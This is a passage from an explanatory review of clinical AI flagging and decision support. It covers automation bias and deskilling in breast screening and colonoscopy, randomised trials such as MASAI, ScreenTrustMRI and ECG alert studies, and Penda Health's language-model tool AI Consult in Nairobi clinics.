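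| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

If radiologists using the software had found cancers at the same rate as those without it, they would have found about 36 rather than 20. The other 16 may be cancers they missed because they trusted the tag.

The difference could also be due to chance. With so few cancers, a simple test gives about a 6% probability of a chance difference at least this large. Radiologists could also switch programs, and one who noticed something suspicious in a tagged examination may have gone back to the usual software to submit the report. That would have moved some cancers into the control group.

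The recall rates do not fit careless reading either. If radiologists had trusted the tag too much, they would probably have recalled fewer of the tagged women, but they recalled slightly more. They may have recalled more women for harmless findings while overlooking some cancers, but the figures cannot show whether they did.

The comparison could also understate the problem. Some radiologists in the control group had seen the tag in their list before they switched programs, so it may have influenced them too. Evans and colleagues also found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In PRAIM's tagged examinations, radiologists found cancer in about one or two women in 10,000. Because the tag groups together cases where cancer is very rare, it could lead even radiologists who do not particularly trust it to miss cancers.

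Follow-up should help to settle this, because if the tag causes misses, more interval cancers should appear among tagged women whose images radiologists read with the software. Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, PRAIM's estimated gain of one more cancer found per 1,000 women, or about 260 in total, already accounts for them.

### Loss of unaided skill

The main evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after.

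| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

On days without the software, the detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

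Randomised trials generally find that such software raises detection, yet the last row of the table shows that these doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had before they ever used it. If deskilling were the whole explanation, they would have lost enough skill in a few months to cancel out the software's help. It seems more likely that detection fell at least partly because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

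The mix of patients probably did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for the change. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes the missing inspection times and points out that the doctors' detection rates were below the American target of 35%.

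Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period gives way to a more typical one. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any loss of skill may have mostly affected less dangerous growths.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. It measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

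| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before using it, but the trial cannot rule out a harmful effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so their normal progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

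The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is gone. This seems plausible, because three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a skill. A simpler explanation would be that the Polish doctors paid less attention on days without the software, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less focused and motivated.

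Other results are also fairly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software did not decline, although doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. Beginners who train with the software might never learn to search properly, but *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with it later scored better on measures of quality than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain that result.

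Readers who see flags only after they decide may be at less risk, because they still practise reading every case unaided. Their first decisions also give the hospital a continuous record of their unaided performance, which it would not have if the software marked the images from the start.

### An unaided reading first

Pesapane's experiment tested whether making a decision first protects radiologists from wrong advice, and found that it helped only a little. When radiologists saw a wrong suggestion after recording a correct answer, they switched to the wrong one 33.9% of the time. When the wrong suggestion appeared first, they followed it 36.1% of the time. The true difference may be even smaller, because the 36.1% may include mistakes they would have made without the suggestion.

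The experiment exaggerates the size of the problem, since half of the women had cancer and 30% of the suggestions were wrong. But it suggests that an unaided reading is not enough to stop radiologists from accepting wrong flags.

Readers should be less likely to be falsely reassured if they search the image before seeing what the software found. But they may still search less carefully if they know that the software will check their work. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. A hospital could reduce this risk by not telling readers which of their cases the software will check.

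### Explanations and training

In the same experiment, adding a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI roughly halved both error rates, to 17.8% when the suggestion came first and 17.2% when it came second. A heat map that highlights normal tissue may help a radiologist see that the suggestion is wrong. The radiologists may also have improved with practice, if they all used the heat maps last. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map can make a wrong answer more convincing, because it shows which areas influenced the AI but not why.

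Evidence on teaching readers about a system's typical errors is less direct. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers a half-hour session with ten sample cases and a page on the AI's accuracy and typical errors. The training may be why these readers rejected so many of the AI's false marks on calcium deposits, but every reader received it, so the study cannot measure its effect. Training that lists only false alarms could also make readers more likely to reject correct flags, as the NHS arbitrators did. It should therefore include cancers the system misses and cancers it catches but readers tend to dismiss.

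Dratsch also recommends making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA. Radiologists may think harder if they have to justify every decision, but if they have to justify only the flags they reject, they have a reason to accept every flag.

### Planted cases and days without the system

A hospital could secretly add old cases with known answers to a reader's normal work. Evans and colleagues did this with 100 mammograms, so it is practical. The most useful cases would be cancers that the software misses and healthy patients whom it wrongly flags. Dratsch, Pesapane and their colleagues used wrong suggestions in this way to measure over-reliance, but they did not test whether planting cases regularly reduces it.

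Planted cases could reveal a serious problem without years of follow-up. A hospital would need about 40 readings of planted cancers with the software and 40 without it to have a good chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity as large as the one Taib and colleagues found, from 71% to 39%. Detecting a smaller fall, from 71% to 61%, would take more than 300 of each. A department could collect that many, but it would be a lot for a single reader.

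Regular days without the system would give readers practice, but the Polish results suggest that this may not be enough to preserve their skill. The doctors there already did almost half of their colonoscopies without the software, and they may still have lost skill. The Norwegian trial suggests that any loss may disappear after a longer break from the software. Neither study compared doctors who had such breaks with doctors who did not.

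### Monitoring

The share of alerts that each reader accepts is easy to monitor but hard to interpret. Suppose two radiologists each see 100 alerts, 9 of which are correct, and each accepts 48. The first accepts all 9 correct alerts and 39 wrong ones, while the second accepts 4 correct alerts and 44 wrong ones. Their acceptance rates are identical, but the first catches more than twice as many cancers. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but as with the lung-clot software, the rate alone does not show the cause.

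Acceptance rates also don't cover cases that the software did not flag. For those, a hospital could monitor how long readers spend on each image and how many cancers they find without help. Pesapane suggests that readers write a line about every disagreement with the software and learn to notice when they have started to read faster. Noticing this alone is hard, because people who rely too much on a system may not feel that anything has changed. Software that records reading times, as PRAIM's did, could show readers whether they have sped up.

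## What randomised trials show about patients

Correct flags help readers find cancers they had missed, but trust in the software can make them miss others. To learn which effect is larger, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors use the system with patients whose doctors don't. Random assignment is the best way to make the two groups alike in every other respect. PRAIM and ASSURE, large German and American studies of breast screening, did not use random assignment, so the size of the gains they found remains uncertain.

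### What to compare

A full evaluation measures the expert alone, the model alone and the two together. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a model alone in 90%, and doctors with the model in 85%. A trial without a model-only group would correctly show that the model helped doctors, but not that they often overrode good advice. How much this matters depends on whether the model could be allowed to decide alone. In NHS breast screening it could not, so the useful comparison there is with readers' current performance.

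AuntMinnie describes a Stockholm study that compared four strategies on the same 55,581 women: two radiologists, one radiologist with AI, AI alone, and two radiologists with AI. One radiologist with AI detected 261 cancers, and two radiologists detected 250. Using the same women for every strategy removes chance differences between groups. But each woman receives only one course of care, so comparing the strategies' effects on health requires separate groups.

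### Revealing the flag for half of the patients

The cleanest way to test a flag is to run the model on every patient but show doctors the result for only a random half. The computer stores the other results, so researchers can later compare flagged patients whose doctors saw the flag with flagged patients whose doctors didn't.

Storing the hidden flags helps because most patients get no flag and cannot benefit from one. Suppose a model runs on 40,000 patients, doctors see its flags for a random half of them, and it flags 1,000 patients in each half. Among flagged patients, 100 have a serious complication when doctors don't see the flag and 70 when they do. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. In each half, 380 unflagged patients also have a complication, so the totals are 480 and 450, a difference that chance often produces. Researchers who had not stored the hidden flags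 would have only the totals.

If the same doctor treats patients in both groups, seeing some flags may make the doctor more alert to similar patients whose flags are hidden. Researchers can avoid this by randomising doctors or clinics instead of patients. They then need more patients, because those who share a doctor tend to receive similar care.

### Choosing the outcome

The table lists possible outcomes for a screening trial, from the weakest evidence of benefit to the strongest.

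| Outcome | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Agreement between doctors and the model | They may agree on wrong answers |
| Cancers found | Some would never have caused harm |
| Interval cancers | Some grew too fast for any reader to have caught them |
| Advanced cancers | An earlier diagnosis does not always lengthen life |
| Deaths | A trial needs many patients and many years to detect a difference |

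An improvement in one outcome doesn't guarantee an improvement in a later one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients in which software raised the share found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain came mostly from growths under 10 mm, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people developed bowel cancer. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) reports that MRI found more early cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones.

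Part of the reason is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime. Doctors cannot tell which cancers these are, so they treat nearly all the cancers they find, and some patients have surgery or radiotherapy they do not need.

Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis by counting all the cancers in both groups for years afterwards. If a system only leads to earlier diagnoses, the group without it will catch up as the same cancers are diagnosed later. Any gap that never closes is overdiagnosis. Few trials last long enough to show this. *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (2025) gives the first results of a trial of extra scans for women with dense breasts. It concludes that the scans could lead to earlier detection but does not estimate overdiagnosis.

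### The MASAI trial

The largest completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI, which assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, Transpara, the system from the Dutch and Danish studies, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). According to ScreenPoint Medical (2024), which makes Transpara, radiologists could see the score for every examination, as well as marks on suspicious areas when the score was 8 or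 higher.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and made 44% fewer readings. Springer Medicine reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, or about 1.2 and 2.1 per woman. The researchers did not measure how much time this saved. In the same analysis, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had false alarms.

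Radiologists found cancer in 72 per 1,000 women with a score of 10, about 12 times the rate for the whole AI group.

### More cancers found, but few interval cancers avoided

The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 rather than 93. Doctors had therefore diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group by the end of follow-up.

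Some of these 65 would probably have appeared at the next screening round or later. Others may be overdiagnosed, and part of the difference may be chance. The next round could help separate these explanations, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI brought diagnoses forward. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of MASAI's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

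The types of cancer found are only weak evidence. In the interim analysis, 25% of the cancers found with AI were in situ, the early form that may never spread, compared with 19% of those found without it. That difference could be due to chance, and most of the cancers in both groups were invasive.

The rise in sensitivity largely reflects the additional cancers found at screening, since each one raises sensitivity, including any that were overdiagnosed. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

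### What non-inferiority establishes

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Such a trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. MASAI's margin was 20%, which would mean about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women screened.

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its target. This is good evidence that a service can cut its readings by nearly half without interval cancers rising by more than 20%. Whether a smaller rise would be acceptable in exchange for fewer readings is a value judgement, and health services that are less short of radiologists might judge it differently.

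The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. AusDoc reported in its headline that AI cuts them by 12%, and a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) calls the reduction clinically relevant. But the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time.

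The AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous interval cancers. It had 75 invasive ones, and the control group had 89. The counts were 38 and 48 for tumours larger than 2 cm, and 43 and 59 for the more aggressive subtypes. These figures are encouraging, but one tumour can belong to all three categories, and each difference is small enough to be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

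The result may not carry over to every country. The radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine, and that its readers had moderate to high experience. Women are screened every two years in Sweden and every three in England, so a cancer missed in England has longer to grow before the next screen.

### Why MASAI cannot isolate the effect of flags

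MASAI changed several things at once. The score determined how many radiologists read each examination, radiologists could see the score as they read, and marks showed them suspicious areas. A radiologist might have found an additional cancer because of a mark, or because they searched longer after seeing a score of 10. Having one radiologist instead of two read low-scoring examinations may have caused some misses, but the other changes more than made up for any such misses.

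Separating these effects would require more groups, such as one in which the score decides the number of readers but is hidden from them. MASAI also had no group in which AI read alone, so it cannot show complementarity, and it did not test flags that appear only after a radiologist has decided.

### An MRI scan for women with high scores

Experts may reject a correct flag on a mammogram that has already been read as negative, and better software may not solve this problem. NHS arbitrators rejected about three-quarters of the correct flags on cancers that the original screen had missed, perhaps because many of those cancers were barely visible. ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, offered flagged women a different test instead of asking anyone to look at their mammograms again.

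Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported the first results in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Their software, AISmartDensity, averages the scores of three models. One estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer in the next five years, another estimates how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third looks for signs of cancer.

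The software scored the mammograms of 59,354 women. The researchers invited 3,821 women whom radiologists had cleared but whose scores were in roughly the top 7%, and 1,315 (34%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly chose 663 of them to be offered an MRI scan, and 559 had one. The other 652 continued with ordinary screening.

The scans found cancer in 36 of the 559 women, or 64 per 1,000. Most of the cancers were invasive, and the median size was 13 mm. An earlier Dutch trial called DENSE, which offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, found cancer in 16.5 per 1,000. The two trials took place in different countries, but the fourfold difference suggests that the software selects women better than density alone does.

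MRI also produced false alarms. Of the 559 women, 95 needed further tests. Doctors took biopsies from 71 women, 35 of whom did not have cancer. Salim and colleagues estimate that each cancer cost about as much to find as in ordinary mammography screening, assuming an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram.

### Fewer cancers detected late

The main results appeared in *The Lancet* in November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" over 27 months was 4.8 per 1,000 women in the group offered MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 in the group not offered it. An early detection failure was an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes.

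With about 650 women in each group, these rates amount to roughly 3 and 17 women. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but with counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%.

Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, adds that the rate was just under 3 per 1,000 among women the software had rated as low risk. Without MRI, women with high scores were therefore about nine times as likely to have a cancer detected late. The software had flagged the right group, and MRI brought that group's rate close to everyone else's.

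### Why a new test can succeed

A radiologist who rereads a flagged mammogram has no new information except the flag. If dense tissue hides the tumour, neither a second reader nor a mark in the right place will make it visible. MRI adds information because it detects an injected contrast agent that collects in most tumours, and dense tissue does not make the scan less sensitive.

The new test also means that no doctor has to judge whether the software is right about an image that looks normal, as an arbitrator must. In ScreenTrustMRI, a woman could have the scan without any radiologist agreeing that her mammogram looked suspicious, so radiologists could not block a flag through automation neglect. The model did not have to locate the cancer either. In 16 of the 36 women with cancer, the score for general risk or hidden tumours was higher than the score for visible signs. A system that scored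 only visible signs might have ranked some of these women too low to flag.

Still, some of the 36 mammograms showed faint signs of cancer in hindsight. Salim and colleagues planned a further study in which radiologists would re-read the mammograms of everyone in the trial. If the radiologists recognised most of the cancers, a second reading could provide much of MRI's benefit at a fraction of the cost. The case for MRI would be stronger if they recognised few and also raised many false alarms.

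### What ScreenTrustMRI leaves out

Both groups consisted of women with high scores, so the trial tests the effect of MRI on women the software selected. It does not compare the software with other ways of selecting women, such as by breast density, age or family history. That would require randomly assigning women to different selection methods and offering the same number of scans under each.

The definition of early detection failure also seems to favour MRI. Only about three women in the MRI group counted as failures, yet the scans had found three cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the tumours that surgeons removed were 17 mm or larger. The researchers therefore appear to have left out cancers found by MRI. Under that rule, a 20 mm tumour counts as a failure if a mammogram finds it two years later but not if MRI finds it straight away. This is defensible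 because the scan did lead to an earlier diagnosis, but counting the large tumours that MRI found would considerably narrow the gap between the two groups.

Overdiagnosis is another open question. MRI found 36 cancers, but the group offered MRI had about 14 fewer late detections. Many of the other cancers would probably still have been small when the next mammogram found them, and some might never have caused harm. Only comparing the total number of cancers in each group over a longer period can show how many would never have caused harm.

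The benefit to a whole screening programme would also be smaller than the fivefold difference suggests. The final paper covers 59,810 women with clear mammograms, of whom 4,555 had high scores. At the trial's rates, about 120 late detections would occur among women with high scores and about 160 among those with low scores. Offering MRI to every woman with a high score would prevent about a third of all these late detections if all of the women offered it responded like the volunteers, but only about 12% if 34% accepted. Uptake might be higher in a routine programme, since women who joined the trial had only a 50% chance of being offered a scan.

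DENSE shows how much uptake can matter. Interval cancers fell by about half among all the women invited for MRI, and by more than 80% among those who had the scan. The larger figure may overstate the effect of MRI, because women who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline.

The trial took place at one hospital with mammography machines from one manufacturer, and the software is not approved for clinical use. Nobody yet knows whether the earlier diagnoses save lives. Хусаинов (2026) reports in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* that two of the researchers co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging.

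### Alerts from electrocardiograms

Trials in heart disease come closer to the ideal test of a flag. In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) tested a model that detects a weakly pumping heart from an ordinary ECG. They randomly assigned 120 US primary care teams either to see the model's results or to work as usual. The model analysed the ECGs of all 22,641 patients, so the researchers knew which patients in the control group it had flagged without their care teams seeing the result.

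Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients when they could see the results and 1.6% when they could not. The difference was much clearer among the 6% of patients whom the model flagged:

| Flagged patients | Doctors saw the flag | Doctors did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| Received a diagnosis of a weakly pumping heart | 19.5% | 14.5% |

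For every 100 flagged patients, showing doctors the flag led to about 11 or 12 more scans and 5 more diagnoses. The additional scans led to a diagnosis about as often as those doctors would have ordered anyway. But half of the flagged patients had no scan within 90 days, which suggests that doctors did not follow up on many flags. The main outcome was diagnosis, so the trial cannot show whether these patients lived longer.

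*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that measured deaths and involved 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. When a patient's ECG suggested a high risk of death, the AI system warned doctors in the intervention group. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), meaning that the risk of death at any given time was 17% lower in the intervention group.

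Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, where the hazard ratio was 0.69. We would expect this pattern if the alerts caused the benefit, and these patients also received more intensive care. But the overall result only just reached statistical significance, and one secondary result looks implausibly large. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the intervention group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most treatments for heart disease have a smaller effect. The alert also did not identify what was wrong, so it is unclear which change in care saved lives. Another trial elsewhere would need to find a similar effect before hospitals could expect the same benefit.

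In both ECG trials, as in ScreenTrustMRI, the flag led to a new step, such as a scan or closer monitoring. None of the three trials depended on a doctor seeing the problem in the original recording or image.

### When people and AI do worse together

These results can seem to conflict with a well-known finding from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

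Whether people working with AI did better than the more accurate of the two alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment, people alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time, AI alone 73%, and people with AI 69%. In another, people alone identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, AI alone 73%, and people with AI 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

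The screening and ECG trials don't contradict this, because they compare doctors who have AI with doctors who do not. Vaccaro and colleagues also found a benefit on that comparison. Many of the experiments also showed people AI advice on every case, whereas a flagging system flags only a few, usually those where it has strong evidence. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction of how well flags will work, but it is a good reason to include the model working alone in any comparison.

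Later reviews of AI in medicine have mostly used current practice as their benchmark too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that compared screening with and without AI. In three randomised or paired trials, the detection rate with AI was 1.13 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 1.55. In five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, the ratio was 1.22 (interval 1.08 to 1.37).

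Ciurescu and colleagues warn that confounding would produce this pattern, in which weaker designs show larger and more precise gains. The warning is fair, but the evidence for it is limited. MASAI alone found a ratio of 1.29, higher than the non-randomised average, and three trials with different designs are too few to give a reliable estimate.

Their review also found that AI alone had a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4% across nine studies. Radiologists using AI in MASAI did better on both, at 80.5% and 98.5%. This hints that radiologists and AI complement each other, but the studies covered different women and followed them for different periods, so the comparison is no substitute for including an AI-only group in the same trial.

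*Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, likewise finds that AI improved detection in randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy. Its evidence that reliance on AI causes harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. MASAI tested a whole way of working, so any cancers its radiologists missed through over-reliance on AI counted against the AI group. But it could not show harms that take longer to develop, such as a gradual loss of skill.

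### The UK trial

A much larger trial is under way in the United Kingdom. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a plan to enrol 700,000 women at 30 screening sites, with AI replacing the second human reader. People will still make the final decision about suspicious mammograms.

This is close to the arrangement that Warren and colleagues simulated with old NHS mammograms, where arbitrators dismissed most of the additional cancers that AI had flagged. Those arbitrators knew their decisions could not affect any patient. The new trial can show whether readers treat the flags differently when their decisions do affect patients. With 30 sites, it can also show how often different machines and patient groups require a change of threshold.

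Its size should give a far more precise estimate of the effect on interval cancers. If each group has 350,000 women, and 1.9 per 1,000 have an interval cancer within three years, as in the English data on fatigue described earlier, the margin of error would be about 11% either way, compared with about 30% in MASAI. If the true reduction from AI were 12%, such a trial would have about a 60% chance of showing it clearly. It would be less precise if the researchers randomised whole sites instead of individual women. The result will take time, because most interval cancers will appear only in the three years after each woman's screen.

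Even 700,000 women are probably too few to show an effect on deaths. If 3 in every 1,000 women would otherwise die of breast cancer over ten years, AI would have to prevent about 12% of those deaths for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the benefit. Screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by about 20–40% among women invited, according to the reviews that Ciurescu and colleagues cite. Replacing one of two readers with AI is likely to add much less. Women in the control group may also have their mammograms read by AI at later screens, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

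The trial will not show how well flags work alongside two human readers, because AI replaces one of them. A service that wants to keep both readers and send back only a few cases, as the Hungarian clinic did, would need a different trial. That trial could run the software on the scans of every woman whom both readers had cleared, and reveal the flags for a random half of them.

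## Language models that check a professional's decisions

The trials described so far tested models that analyse an image or a heart recording. A large language model can check much more of a doctor's work, because it can process the written notes of a visit and comment on the diagnosis, the tests and the prescription.

A mammography system checks every woman for breast cancer, but a language model that checks a clinic visit might warn about a missing temperature reading, an unnecessary antibiotic or a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Some of these errors are common and minor, and others are rare and dangerous, so a single score cannot rank them all and a clinic cannot control the warnings by adjusting one threshold.

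A language model can also give reasons for its warning, whereas a box on a mammogram only shows a radiologist where to look. A good argument may persuade a doctor even when the conclusion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent wording conveys more confidence than the advice deserves, though none of the studies it reviews tested this directly.

The model also gets its information from the person it is checking. A radiologist and an imaging model examine the same picture, but a model that works from notes has only what the doctor asked about and wrote down. It can point out that information is missing but cannot supply it.

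### AI Consult in Nairobi

The largest tests of such a system come from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

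In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes one part of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to the next. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Even after a red pop-up, the clinician can leave the decision as it is.

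At first, Penda ran the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

Penda controls how often each colour appears by rewriting the model's instructions, which include examples of red, yellow and green cases. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, had to trigger a red alert. Incomplete medical histories triggered too many in early tests, so Penda made that rule more lenient. Nobody can calculate in advance what such a change will do, but a clinic can check afterwards whether the colours match the quality of care. Korom and colleagues had independent physicians rate a sample of visits, and compared their ratings with the last colour that AI Consult gave to each part of the visit:

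| Last colour | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours gave information about diagnosis and treatment, but none about the choice of tests. Physicians still found an error in a third of the visits where treatment got a green tick.

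### Errors with and without the alerts

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025, with 57 clinicians using the tool and 49 working without it. AI Consult also ran on the second group's visits, but those clinicians did not see its alerts.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which visits involved AI Consult. The table gives the results for the main study period, March and April. The error rates are approximate, because I calculated them from the published reductions.

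| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The reductions in errors were larger in visits where AI Consult raised a red alert, at 32% for diagnosis and 18% for treatment. This pattern is what we would expect if the alerts prevented errors.

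The ratings are a weak reference standard, though. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only about 61% of the time, and chance alone would give about 50%. Such disagreement mostly hides real differences rather than creating false ones. More seriously, the physicians could judge only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be better note-taking, especially for history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked there or at Penda.

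### Getting clinicians to act

In the first month, the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. About 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda's reviewers thought most of the red alerts were good, so they set out to change how clinicians responded.

Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and they sent each clinician their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among clinicians without it. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month and 13% lower in the main period.

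Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during the first month Penda also fixed a fault that had delayed the alerts, and clinicians had more time to get used to them. Ranking clinicians individually also rewards them for clearing every red alert, including the wrong ones. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

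Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share hardly changed among clinicians without the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence of learning, the opposite of the deskilling that researchers fear in colonoscopy. It could also mean that clinicians learned what to put in the notes to avoid a red result. Taking the tool away for a few weeks would help distinguish these explanations.

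### What happened to the patients

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' own accounts are also a doubtful guide to the quality of their care. Among patients who physicians judged had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group had got the drugs they wanted.

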